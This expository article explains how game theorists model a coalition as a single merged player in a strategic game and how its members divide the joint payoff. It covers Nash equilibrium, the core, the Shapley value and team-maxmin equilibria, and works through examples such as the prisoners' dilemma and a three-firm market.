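# Modelling a coalition as a single player in a strategic game and dividing its payoff among the members

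## Strategic games, coalitional games and the terms used here

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision makers, called players, jointly determine an outcome that matters to each of them. Often some players act as a group, as when firms form a cartel or parties in a parliament vote as a bloc. One common way to analyse such a group is to replace its members with a single player who chooses for all of them and receives the sum of their payoffs, which the members then have to divide. This construction draws on two branches of game theory, one about separate players choosing strategies and one about groups dividing a total.

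### Strategic games

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. All players choose at the same time, and everyone knows who the players are and what all the strategy sets and payoff functions are. A strategy may be a single act, such as setting a price, or a full plan for a long sequence of moves. A pure strategy is one element of a player's strategy set. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over that set, and the player judges the result by its expected payoff.

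A player's best reply to the other players' strategies is a strategy that gives him the highest payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, so nobody can gain by changing his own strategy alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

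The prisoners' dilemma is the usual illustration. These are the payoffs that van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Nash's paper, uses for it, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p to Row, and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so it is Row's only best reply to anything Column might do. The same holds for Column. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

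Not every game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing wants to switch, so the only equilibrium has both players randomising. Other games have several equilibria, which is a more serious problem. Van Damme reports that Nash first defended his concept by arguing that if a theory of rational play singles out one outcome, and the players know the theory, they will conform to it only if that outcome is an equilibrium. This argument does not address games with several equilibria. That matters for coalitions because a coalition's equilibrium payoff can depend on which equilibrium is played.

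Economists often work with strategic games in which the players are firms. Take three firms that sell the same good, produce it at no cost and choose how much to make. The price is 12 minus total output. A firm that makes q units while the other two make Q units between them earns q(12 − q − Q), so its best reply is (12 − Q)/2. If each firm makes 3, the other two make 6 between them, and the best reply to 6 is (12 − 6)/2 = 3. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and in it the price is 3 and each firm earns 9. Nash's theorem for finite games does not cover this market, because quantities vary continuously, but the calculation shows directly that an equilibrium exists. As in the dilemma, the firms would all earn more if they could agree to produce less.

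### Agreements, payments and coalitions

The list of strategies doesn't show whether the players can make a binding agreement, meaning one on actions or payments that someone enforces. The enforcer may be a court; Nash imagined an umpire. The two players in the dilemma would presumably agree to cooperate at once if the agreement were binding, but otherwise each could still gain an extra 1 by breaking his word.

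Transferable utility is the assumption that payoffs can be added up and passed between players one for one, like money. The two players in the dilemma then have a total of 6 to share if both cooperate, and they can divide it 3.5 and 2.5 as easily as 3 and 3. According to *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007), the assumption is accurate if each player's utility is the value he puts on the outcome plus the money he holds, and everyone has enough money to make the payments. It is nearly harmless for firms that care only about profit but much stronger for governments or voters. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive and preferred to write any transfers into the game as moves. However, treating a group as one player with one payoff requires some way of adding up what the members get, and transferable utility is the simplest.

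A coalition is any non-empty set of players. A single player counts as a coalition, and so does the set of all players, which game theorists call the grand coalition. An outsider is a player who is not in the coalition under discussion. A coalition structure is a division of all the players into non-overlapping coalitions. Three firms have five possible coalition structures: all separate, all together, and three in which two firms join and the third stays alone.

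The merged player is the single player who replaces a coalition, and the merged game is the resulting strategic game. The sharing rule specifies how the coalition's members divide their total payoff.

### Coalitional games

When studying how to divide a payoff, game theorists often leave out strategies. A coalitional game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for each coalition S, called its worth, which represents the total its members can obtain together. The function v is called the characteristic function, and by convention the empty set has worth zero.

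The game is superadditive if any two coalitions with no member in common can do at least as well together as apart, that is, if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). No coalition structure then yields a larger total than the grand coalition of all players, so the remaining question is how the players should divide its worth, v(N).

One answer is the core, the set of divisions of v(N) in which every coalition receives at least its own worth and so has no reason to leave. The core can be empty, as it is when any two of three players can earn 1 together, all three together also earn 1, and a single player earns nothing. Kalai's example of this game is a parliament that needs 50 votes to pass a law and has parties with 12, 38 and 49 votes. Despite their different sizes, any two of the parties can pass a law and none can do so alone.

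A core division would have to give each pair at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three players would need at least 1.5 in total, but they have only 1. For example, players 1 and 2 might agree to take a half each. Player 3, left with nothing, offers player 2 a share of 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Player 1 then offers player 3 a half, which beats 0.4, so two players again split the payoff equally and the third gets nothing. The game is superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee a nonempty core.

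Lloyd Shapley proposed a different answer in 1953, one that always exists and is always a single division. Let the players arrive one at a time, in an order drawn at random with all orders equally likely. Each player receives the amount by which his arrival raises the worth of the group already present. His Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the orders. In symbols, with n players in all and s members in coalition S, player i receives

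φᵢ(v) = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i. The second bracket is what i adds when he completes S. The first is the probability that he does complete it: the s − 1 others in S can arrive before him in (s − 1)! orders, the n − s remaining players can follow in (n − s)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether.

In the game where any two players earn 1, the calculation for player 1 goes as follows.

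| Coalition S that player 1 completes | Probability | What he adds |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0! 2!/3! = 1/3 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1! 1!/3! = 1/6 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1! 1!/3! = 1/6 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2! 0!/3! = 1/3 | 0 |

His value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, because he adds something only when he arrives second, which happens in two of the six orders. By symmetry, the other two players also get 1/3.

That division is not in the core, because any two players receive 2/3 between them but could get 1 by forming their own coalition. The Shapley value is therefore better read as an assessment of the players' positions than as a forecast of the bargaining outcome. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects.

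Shapley justified the formula as the only one that meets four requirements. The players divide the whole of v(N); two players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same; a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing; and the value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers the last requirement, additivity, the weakest as a principle of fairness, because it mainly makes the solution easy to compute. In 1985 H. Peyton Young derived the same formula without additivity or the requirement about players who contribute nothing, by asking instead that a player's payment depend only on what he adds to coalitions.

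In 1950 Nash proposed that two players choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Each player's gain is what he receives minus his disagreement payoff, the amount he would get if the talks failed. With transferable utility, this Nash bargaining solution gives each player his disagreement payoff plus half of the amount by which the agreement raises their total payoff.

All of this takes the numbers v(S) as given. Serrano notes that a characteristic function rests on the implicit assumption that the players outside S cannot stop S from getting its worth. This is false in the three-firm market, where what two firms earn together depends on how much the third produces. The strategic game therefore does not give the pair a single worth, and the modeller has to choose a way of computing one.

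### Two branches and the origin of the merged player

Textbooks call the theory of strategic games non-cooperative and the theory of coalitional games cooperative. These names are misleading because, as van Damme points out, the players in both theories want as much utility as they can get. *Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate* (Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2003) adopts van Damme and Furth's earlier view that the two kinds of model differ in how much detail they include. In a non-cooperative model, the theorist lists every possibility of cooperation as a move, and the players can do nothing else. In a cooperative model, the theorist deliberately leaves the list incomplete, and the players may act outside the stated rules.

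The prisoner's dilemma can be modelled non-cooperatively or cooperatively. A non-cooperative model adds a contract that commits both players to cooperate if both sign it; if either refuses, they play the original game. Both signing is then a Nash equilibrium in which each gets 3, because a player who refuses to sign gets only 1. Neither signing is also an equilibrium, since one signature alone changes nothing. A cooperative model specifies that each player alone is worth 1 and the pair is worth 6, and leaves out how they reach their deal.

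Nash considered the detailed kind of model more fundamental because a theorist can always turn negotiations into moves. Van Damme accepts this but warns that the resulting game may be too complicated to be useful, and Serrano adds that its predictions can be very sensitive to the details of the procedure. Both complaints seem fair, and they explain the appeal of a half-detailed model such as a merged game. The coalition's members coordinate and pay each other in ways that the original rules do not mention, while those rules still apply in full between the coalition and the outsiders. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) follows the same pattern, with bargaining inside each coalition and non-cooperative play between coalitions.

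The practice of treating a group as one player goes back to the founding book of game theory, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They had a complete theory for two players with strictly opposed interests, but they argued that with three or more players the choice of allies becomes decisive. So they reduced the larger problem to the two-player case. They made the coalition one player, whose strategies are all the combinations of its members' strategies, and everybody else a second player, whose only aim is to hold the coalition's payoff down. The coalition's worth is the payoff it can secure in this two-player game.

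Nash, by contrast, described his theory as resting on the "absence of coalitions", with each participant acting independently and without communication. His players pursue their own interests rather than trying to harm others. In the three-firm market, a third firm bent on harming the other two would flood the market until the price was zero and earn nothing itself, whereas Nash's third firm picks its best reply. A theorist who merges two firms and then looks for a Nash equilibrium therefore combines the two traditions, taking the idea of a group as one player from von Neumann and Morgenstern and the outsider that pursues its own profit from Nash.

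Von Neumann had considered studying many players without coalitions before Nash published anything on it. Vohra and Ray quote his letter of 5 November 1949 to the mathematician David Gale, in which he called the idea attractive and said that it had occurred to him too. He had dropped it for what he called "the coalition-type procedure" because he "didn't see how to exploit it". Vohra and Ray also quote a biographer, Bhattacharya, who thought that von Neumann was repelled by the notion of people failing to work together for mutual benefit, but the letter gives the more ordinary reason that he already knew how to work on problems with coalitions.

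## How a coalition is turned into one player

Merging a coalition changes the list of players, the strategy sets and the payoffs of a strategic game. Carpente and colleagues write the change as a short recipe, which starts from a game g and a coalition S:

1. Remove the members of S from the list of players and add one new player, p(S).
2. Let each strategy of p(S) be one combination of the members' strategies. If one member has three strategies and the other has four, p(S) has twelve.
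3. For every way of playing the whole game, pay p(S) the sum of the members' payoffs.
4. Leave the outsiders' strategies and payoffs as they were.

Merging the members of a coalition S into a single player p(S) gives a new game, g(S). If player i has strategy set Xᵢ and payoff function uᵢ in the original game, then the strategy set of p(S) is the product of the members' sets Xᵢ, and its payoff from a combination of strategies x is Σ uᵢ(x), summed over the members of S.

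In the prisoners' dilemma, a merged player who replaces both prisoners has four strategies. The total payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if both defect, so he makes both cooperate. One reason is that he can change both actions at once. Starting from mutual defection, either prisoner loses 1 by switching to cooperation alone, but the merged player gains 4 by switching both. He also cares only about the total, so he prefers Row cooperating while Column defects to mutual defection, even though Row's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Row would agree to this only if Column paid him, which is why the construction needs transferable utility.

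The prisoners' dilemma leaves no outsider once both players merge. Carpente and colleagues have an example with three players, each of whom chooses α or β. Everyone gets 1 if the number of players choosing β is even, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. Merging players 1 and 2 produces the following game, with the merged player's payoff first:

| Merged player's choice for 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses α | Player 3 chooses β |
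|---|---|---|
| α, α | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| α, β | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| β, α | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| β, β | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 3's payoffs are the same as in the original game, because they depend on what players 1 and 2 do and not on who decides it. The merged game still has several equilibria, such as α, α against α and α, β against β. Merging two players therefore doesn't tell us which equilibrium to expect. (Carpente and colleagues also use g(S) to state an axiom about the worth of a coalition, merge invariance, but the construction itself involves no worths.)

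The same steps work for a whole coalition structure. Each coalition becomes one merged player, and the merged players choose simultaneously. Hagen, von Mouche and Weikard (2020), in *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation*, call such a player a "meta player". In an earlier stage of their game, the players choose which coalitions to join, and a membership rule turns these choices into a coalition structure. Finus, von Mouche and Rundshagen, in *On Uniqueness of Coalitional Equilibria*, formally define the second stage as a game whose players are the coalitions, and call a Nash equilibrium of this game a coalitional equilibrium. The coalitional equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game if every coalition has one member, and the strategy combinations that maximise the total payoff if all players form one coalition.

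The number of merged games grows quickly with the number of players. Six players can form 203 coalition structures, each with its own merged game. If the players are identical, only the sizes of the coalitions matter, which leaves 11 distinct cases.

### The three-firm market under every coalition structure

In the three-firm market, separate firms make 3 units each and earn 9. Suppose firms 1 and 2 merge. Their merged player chooses both q₁ and q₂ and earns

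(q₁ + q₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

Only the sum K = q₁ + q₂ matters to the merged player. Its best reply to firm 3 is K = (12 − q₃)/2, the same formula as for a single firm. The merger changes behaviour because one more unit from firm 1 also lowers the price of firm 2's units, a loss that firm 1 ignored when it was independent but that the merged player counts. If firm 3 makes 3 units, two separate firms make 6 in total, whereas the merged player makes 4.5.

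Firm 3's best reply to K is (12 − K)/2. The two best replies meet where K = 4 and q₃ = 4, so the price is 4 and each side earns 16. Firms 1 and 2 together earned 18 when they were separate. They now earn less because firm 3 has raised its output from 3 to 4.

If all three firms merge, they have no rivals. The merged player chooses a total output Q to maximise Q(12 − Q), which gives Q = 6, a price of 6 and a payoff of 36.

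| Coalition structure | Output of each player in the merged game | Price | Payoff of each player in the merged game | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| A merged pair and one firm (three such structures) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| All three merged | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

A single formula covers every row. Let m be the number of players in the merged game and Y the total output. Each player's best reply is to make (12 − others' output)/2, which equals 12 − Y. All m players therefore make the same amount, 12/(m + 1). The price is also 12/(m + 1), so each player earns 144/(m + 1)². *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) gives the general version, in which the price is a − by at total output y, each unit costs c, and each of the m coalitions earns (a − c)²/(b(m + 1)²).

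The size of a coalition does not appear in the formula. If nine of ten firms merged, the group and the remaining firm would each earn 16. In this market, nine factories give the merged player no advantage over a rival with one, because production is free and one factory can make any quantity.

### Randomising together

The market has a coalitional equilibrium under every coalition structure, as the calculations show. More generally, a merged game with finitely many players and strategies is a finite strategic game, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. But a mixed strategy of the merged player is a probability distribution over the members' joint strategies, so the members can correlate their random choices, which they can't do as separate players.

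Two team-mates and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the team-mates cannot see the opponent's choice. The team scores 1 if both team-mates match the opponent and 0 otherwise, and the opponent wants to keep the score down. If each team-mate chooses by tossing his own coin, all four combinations of their choices are equally likely, so both match the opponent with probability 1/4 whatever he does.

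If the team-mates toss separate coins, they cannot guarantee a probability of matching the opponent above 1/4. Suppose they show heads with probabilities p and q. They both match heads with probability pq and tails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The merged player can instead toss one fair coin and have both members show the result, so that they match with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent shows. The opponent can keep the merged player from doing better by also tossing a fair coin.

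The merger doubles what the team can guarantee, even though the team-mates already wanted the same thing, because they can now share a random signal that the opponent cannot observe. Carpente and colleagues call the assumption that members can do this very strong. It is reasonable for partners who can meet beforehand and agree on a secret list of coin tosses, but much less so for members who have no private channel.

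Without a shared signal, the merged game may have no equilibrium. Suppose the merged player chooses both p and q but has to toss a separate coin for each member. If the opponent is even slightly more likely to choose heads, the merged player's only best reply is heads for both members, and if the opponent leans towards tails, it is tails for both. If the opponent is exactly balanced, either of these scores 1/2 and every other choice of p and q scores less. The merged player's best reply is therefore always a predictable pair, and the opponent's best reply to that pair is to choose the other side, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In *Equilibrium binding agreements*, a comment on Ray and Vohra's paper, Haeringer (2004) made the general point that an equilibrium between coalitions may not exist if their members randomise separately, but always exists if each coalition can correlate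 its members' choices.

In *Correlated Equilibrium Strategies with Multiple Independent Randomization Devices*, Pelosse gives each coalition its own independent random device, which corresponds to the mixed strategies of a merged game. Pelosse also requires that each member want to follow the instruction he receives. The matching game meets this requirement, since a team-mate told to show heads knows that his partner will show heads too, and showing tails would only throw away the chance of a match. The prisoners' dilemma does not, because a merged player tells both prisoners to cooperate and each would do better by disobeying. A shared coin is enough to make the team-mates act as one player, but the prisoners also need a binding agreement.

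### Teams that cannot share a coin

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied the case in which team-mates have the same payoff and face a common adversary but cannot correlate. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the team-mates use the separate mixed strategies that guarantee the team the most against the worst the adversary can do. In the matching game each tosses a fair coin and the team gets 1/4.

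That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of the original three-player game, and the best one for the team. In any Nash equilibrium the opponent keeps the score as low as he can, so the team cannot get more than separate play can guarantee, but it can get less. If both team-mates show heads and the opponent shows tails, the score is 0, yet neither team-mate can improve it by switching alone. A merged player would raise the score by switching both choices, so merging the team-mates rules out this coordination failure.

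*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) describes its subject as a solution concept for one agent who controls several resources that cannot communicate, especially in security problems. The equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. An example of such an agent would be an agency whose guards have no radios. Although the agency is a single decision maker, merging its guards into one player who can randomise jointly would overstate what it can do.

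*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result for team-maxmin equilibria from finite games to games with infinitely many strategies. Each player's strategy set must be compact and convex, such as a closed interval when a strategy is a single number. The team's payoff must be bounded and satisfy conditions that include a form of continuity in the team's strategies. The team-maxmin equilibrium is then a pure-strategy equilibrium of the infinite game.

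### What the merged player knows

Unless the modeller prevents it, a player who chooses for every member also knows whatever any member knows. Suppose two partners each receive a card that is independently red or black with equal probability. Each sees only his own card and must name the colour of his partner's. They score 1 if both are right. A merged player who sees both cards always scores 1.

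Partners who cannot talk are both right at most half the time, because each of them is right half the time whatever he says. They can reach that limit by agreeing beforehand that each will name the colour of his own card, since both are then right whenever the cards match. A merged player who sees everything would therefore score twice as much as the pair.

The usual solution is to model the merged player as forgetful. He first acts for one partner, seeing that partner's card. He then acts for the other, seeing the other card but no longer knowing the first card or what he said about it. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. A familiar example is bridge, which four people play in two partnerships, so a theorist can model it as a game between two players. The North-South partnership knows North's hand when it bids for North. When it bids for South, it knows South's hand and the earlier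 bids, which everyone heard, but has forgotten North's hand.

Forgetting also affects randomisation. A player with a perfect memory can achieve the same results whether he draws a complete plan at random before the game or tosses a coin at each move. A forgetful player can do worse by randomising at each move. Suppose one merged player makes both moves in the matching game and has forgotten the first by the time he makes the second. He matches with probability 1/4 if he tosses a coin at each move, and 1/2 if he draws a joint plan before he starts. The team-maxmin equilibrium is in effect the best play of a merged player who can neither remember his earlier moves nor draw a joint plan in advance.

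The lecture notes for *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) compare three kinds of team by what they can communicate, and rank them by how well the team does and how hard its strategy is to compute. The scores in the two games are calculated from the examples above.

| Communication between team-mates | Solution | Matching game | Card game | Difficulty of computing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
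| None at any time | Team-maxmin | 1/4 | 1/2 | Very hard |
| Before play only | Correlated team-maxmin | 1/2 | 1/2 | Sometimes hard |
| Private communication during play | Equilibrium with one fully informed player | 1/2 | 1 | Polynomial |

"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. The fully informed merged player is the easiest to solve for because the team is then an ordinary player in a two-player game with opposed interests. If the team-mates randomise separately, the score involves products of their probabilities, such as pq, and the computer has to search among separate peaks. A shared coin removes these products because the score depends linearly on the probabilities of the joint plans, but there may be an enormous number of plans. If each partner can hold any of ten cards and has two possible replies to each, he has 1,024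 plans, and the pair has more than a million joint plans.

*15-888 Computational Game Solving* also uses a heads-and-tails game to show that team-maxmin play violates the minmax theorem, which says that in a finite two-player game with opposed interests, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold him. In the matching game, the team can guarantee only 1/4 with separate coins, but the opponent cannot hold the team below 1/2. If he tosses a fair coin, two team-mates who always show heads score 1/2. The gap disappears when the team-mates share a coin, so of the three kinds of team, only the kind without a shared coin fails to behave like a single player in a two-player game.

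### Continuous choices

When players choose quantities or positions from a continuous range, economists usually want an equilibrium in pure strategies. The standard existence theorems require each player's payoff to be at least quasi-concave in his own action, which means that any action between two others is at least as good for him as the worse of the two. Such a payoff may have one hump or a flat top but not two separate peaks. Concavity is a stronger condition, under which the action halfway between any two others gives at least the average of their payoffs.

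Before a merger, each player's payoff needs this property only in his own action, but the merged player controls all the partners' actions. *Weak Coalitional Equilibrium* (Gavan, 2022) gives an example where this change is decisive. Player 2 hides an object at a point between 0 and 1 on behalf of player 3, and player 1 chooses where to look. Player 1 loses the square of the distance between the two positions and player 3 gains it, while player 2 doesn't care about the distance. Players 2 and 3 can also each contribute up to 1 to a public good. Every unit contributed costs the contributor 1 and gives each of the two 3/4.

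When the three players are separate, there is a simple equilibrium in which nobody contributes and player 1 looks where player 2 has hidden the object. If players 2 and 3 merge, the merged player contributes in full, since each unit costs 1 and brings in 1.5, and hides the object at whichever end is farther from player 1. No pure equilibrium exists, because player 1 would move to that end and the merged player would then switch to the other. Player 3's payoff is U-shaped in the hiding place, but this did not rule out a pure equilibrium when player 2, who is indifferent to the hiding place, chose it. There is a mixed equilibrium in which the merged player hides the object at each end with probability 1/2 and player 1 looks in the middle.

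Adding payoffs can also produce a total with two peaks when each member's payoff has only one. Suppose a coalition controls a number x between 0 and 10, and its members receive 1/(1 + x) and 1/(11 − x). The first payoff falls as x rises and the second rises, so both are quasi-concave. But their total is about 1.09 at either end and only 0.33 in the middle. If the outsiders' choices change the members' payoffs slightly, the merged player's best choice may jump from one end to the other.

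Finus and colleagues point out that a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. They add that the sum of the payoffs can fail to be quasi-concave even when each payoff is concave in every variable separately. The matching game is an example, since the team's score is linear in p and linear in q but has peaks at both ends. A sum of concave functions, however, is always concave. Finus and colleagues therefore give a simple sufficient condition for every coalition structure to have a coalitional equilibrium, which is that every action set is a closed, bounded interval and every payoff is continuous and concave in all the players' actions together.

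The condition is stronger than necessary, and the three-firm market does not meet it. When firm 3 makes nothing, firm 1 earns 36 if it makes 6 and firm 2 makes 0, and earns nothing if it makes 0 and firm 2 makes 12. Halfway between, firm 1 makes 3 and firm 2 makes 6, and firm 1 earns 9, but concavity would require at least 18. The merged player's total profit, K(12 − K − q₃), is still concave, because the quadratic terms in the two firms' profits add up to −K². Checking the merged player's payoff directly can therefore show that a merged game has an equilibrium even when the condition fails.

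Ray and Vohra assume less about each payoff, only that it is continuous and quasi-concave in the coalition's joint action, but they also define equilibrium differently. They call a coalition's choice a best response if no other choice would make some member better off without making another worse off. In the example with x between 0 and 10, every value of x is a best response, because any change makes one of the two members worse off. A merged player who maximises the total would choose only 0 or 10. Ray and Vohra's theorem therefore suits coalitions whose members cannot pay each other, and it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium of the merged game. For transferable utility, they separately assume that these best responses exist.

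Gavan weakens the requirement further by supposing that a coalition changes its action only if every member strictly gains. An equilibrium then exists if at least one member of each coalition has a payoff that is continuous and quasi-concave in the joint action. The proof makes that member the coalition's leader, who chooses every member's action to maximize his own payoff. The game among the leaders has a Nash equilibrium, and no coalition can change its action to the benefit of all its members, because its leader cannot gain. But a leader can choose very differently from a merged player. If player 2 leads in the hiding game, he makes player 3 pay the full contribution and pays nothing himself.

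All these results take the coalition structure as given. *A Social Coalitional Equilibrium Existence Lemma* (Ichiishi, 1981) instead lets the members of a society form coalitions, while outsiders still influence what each coalition gets. Its social coalitional equilibrium combines Nash equilibrium with the core, so it must also withstand attempts to form new coalitions. Curvature cannot guarantee this, so Ichiishi's approach also requires a condition called balancedness, which fails in the game where any two of three players can earn 1 together.

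### Uniqueness, costs and technology

Finus and colleagues regard the existence of an equilibrium as an easier problem than its uniqueness. In models where players first choose their coalitions, players can work out whether joining is worthwhile only if every coalition structure has a definite payoff. Such models therefore need each merged game to have exactly one equilibrium.

For markets in which firms choose quantities of the same good, Finus and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under every coalition structure if each firm has a capacity limit and costs that rise at an increasing rate, and if the price falls at a constant or increasing rate as output grows. A similar result holds for contributions to a public good.

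Because costs in the three-firm market are zero rather than rising at an increasing rate, only each coalition's total output is unique. A merged pair facing one rival always makes 4 units, but it may make 2 in each factory or all 4 in one. The merged player and the rival are indifferent between these plans. The two merged firms might not be, because a firm that makes nothing earns nothing until its partner pays it. If the factories were identical and their costs rose at an increasing rate, the merged player would have a reason to use both equally.

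Unequal costs make the choice of factory matter more. Suppose firm 2 now pays 2 per unit to produce, while firms 1 and 3 still produce for free. As separate firms they make 3.5, 1.5 and 3.5 units, the price is 3.5, and firms 1 and 2 earn 12.25 and 2.25, a total of 14.5. If firms 1 and 2 merge, the merged player closes firm 2's factory and makes 4 units in firm 1's. It earns 16, so the merger gains 1.5, whereas the same merger loses 2 when all three firms have equal costs.

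The recipe handles this case unchanged, because the merged player already chooses how much each factory makes. It does not allow for new ways of producing. The payoff of p(S) is the sum of the members' old payoffs, so its costs are the sum of their old costs. Hagen and colleagues warn that this may be unrealistic when firms merge. The merged firm may run one head office instead of two, or use one partner's patent in the other's factory. The modeller then has to write a new payoff function for p(S), and any gain from the merger will combine the effects of acting together and of better technology.

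## Dividing the joint payoff among the members

The merged player that replaces firms 1 and 2 in the three-firm market earns 16, but the construction does not specify how the two firms divide it. This is harmless as long as the division does not affect the coalition's actions. Whether the division affects them depends on which actions the members can commit to and whether they can pay each other.

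### Members who can commit and pay

In the version of the market where firm 2 pays 2 per unit, its costs are higher than firm 1's, so the merged player closes firm 2's factory. If firm 2 objects and gets firm 1 to agree that firm 2 will make 1 of the pair's 4 units, the price is still 4, so firm 1 earns 12 and firm 2 earns 2. Firm 1 can then offer firm 2 a payment of 3 to close the factory. Firm 1 would make all 4 units and keep 13, and firm 2 would get 3, so each would gain 1.

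If a joint action doesn't have the largest total payoff, the members can switch to one whose total is larger by c, compensate whoever loses by the switch and split c among themselves. An agreement is efficient, meaning that no other agreement makes every member better off, if and only if the joint action maximises the total payoff and the members share out all of it. Border (2004) gives this result in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper of the same title.

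The proof doesn't depend on how the members share the joint payoff. Members who disagree about the shares will therefore still agree on the action, and the merged player is well defined without a sharing rule. Firm 3 doesn't need to know the rule either, because its profit depends on how much the other two firms produce, not on how they split their profit.

Ray and Vohra connect this to the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach the same total whoever has the legal rights at the start. They doubt that bargaining among all the players always reaches that total, since a group may leave the talks, but the argument is sound inside a coalition whose members have already signed an agreement. It requires extra money to be worth the same to a member however much he has. If firm 2's owner became more attached to his factory as he grew richer, the factory might stay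 open only if he received a large enough share.

A coalition may also have to agree on the split before it knows the total. With four zero-cost firms facing the same demand, a merged pair would earn 9 if the other two stayed separate and 16 if they also merged. In the bargaining model of *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999), a proposal therefore lists a division for every coalition structure that can still form. The players bargain over coalitions and divisions together, whereas a closely related model by Francis Bloch fixes the division rule in advance. Ray and Vohra see their results as justifying Bloch's assumption when the players are identical.

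### Members who cannot pay each other

Suppose the law forbids payments between firms 1 and 2 but they can still commit to quantities. Firm 2 will no longer agree to close its factory, because it would get nothing. Suppose also that firm 3's output stays at 4. If only firm 1 produces, its best output is 4 units, and the two firms earn 16 and 0. If only firm 2 produces, its best output is 3 units, and they earn 0 and 9. In one compromise between these, firm 1 makes 2.25 units and firm 2 makes 1.25, and they earn about 10.1 and 3.1. These outcomes lie on the coalition's efficient frontier, where one firm can gain only if the other loses.

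Total output along this frontier runs from 3 to 4, so choosing a split also means choosing how much to produce, which affects firm 3's earnings. If firm 1 is the coalition's only producer, the best replies meet at 4 units each and firm 3 earns 16. If firm 2 is the only producer, the best replies meet at 8/3 units for firm 2 and 14/3 for firm 3, and firm 3 earns about 21.8.

Ray and Vohra treat the coalition as "a player with an incomplete preference ordering", which prefers one joint action to another only if the members agree on the ranking. This differs from indifference. A player who was indifferent between the outcomes (16, 0) and (0, 9) would prefer (1, 9) to (16, 0), but the coalition still couldn't rank those two. Every point on the frontier is a best response for such a coalition, so the three-firm market has a range of equilibria, and choosing among them requires something outside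 the model. Payments would remove the problem, since the members could compare totals. Ray and Vohra point out that the coalition's set of payoffs then reduces to a single number, provided that the payments don't affect the other players' choices.

A modeller can also complete the ordering by giving each member a welfare weight and having the coalition maximise the weighted sum of payoffs. The coalition again has one objective, like an ordinary merged player, but the modeller must judge how much one member's payoff counts against another's. That judgement might reflect bargaining strength or an idea of fairness. When members can pay each other without limit, the weights must be equal. If firm 1 had a heavier weight, every unit of money moved from firm 2 to firm 1 would raise the weighted sum, so it would have no maximum.

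No choice of weights leads to a compromise in this market, because the frontier curves inward, below the straight line from (16, 0) to (0, 9). The weighted sum is therefore always largest at one of the two ends. Firm 1 produces all the coalition's output if firm 2's weight is less than 16/9 of firm 1's, and firm 2 does if it is more. The firms would do better to toss a coin for the right to produce than to compromise. With firm 3's output still at 4, the coin toss gives them 8 and 4.5 on average, while the compromise that gives firm 1 a certain 8 leaves firm 2 with about 4.3. If a frontier curves outward, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, and the weights select a compromise.

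### Members who choose their own effort

Partners can often sign a binding contract on how to split the money but not on how hard each of them will work, because nobody can prove how hard a colleague worked.

Suppose two partners produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the partner who makes it e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is e, and each unit of effort adds 1 to output, so a merged player would set both efforts at 1. Output would be 2, each partner's cost would be 1/2, and the surplus (output minus costs) would be 1. If the partners instead choose their efforts separately and share the output equally, each receives only half of what he adds, so he stops at an effort of 1/2. Output is then 1, each partner's cost is 1/8, and the surplus is 3/4.

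Other percentages give other efforts, since each partner's effort equals his share:

| Who chooses the efforts | Partner 1's share | Efforts | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Each partner | 3/4 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1 | 11/16 |
| Each partner | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Merged player | any | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

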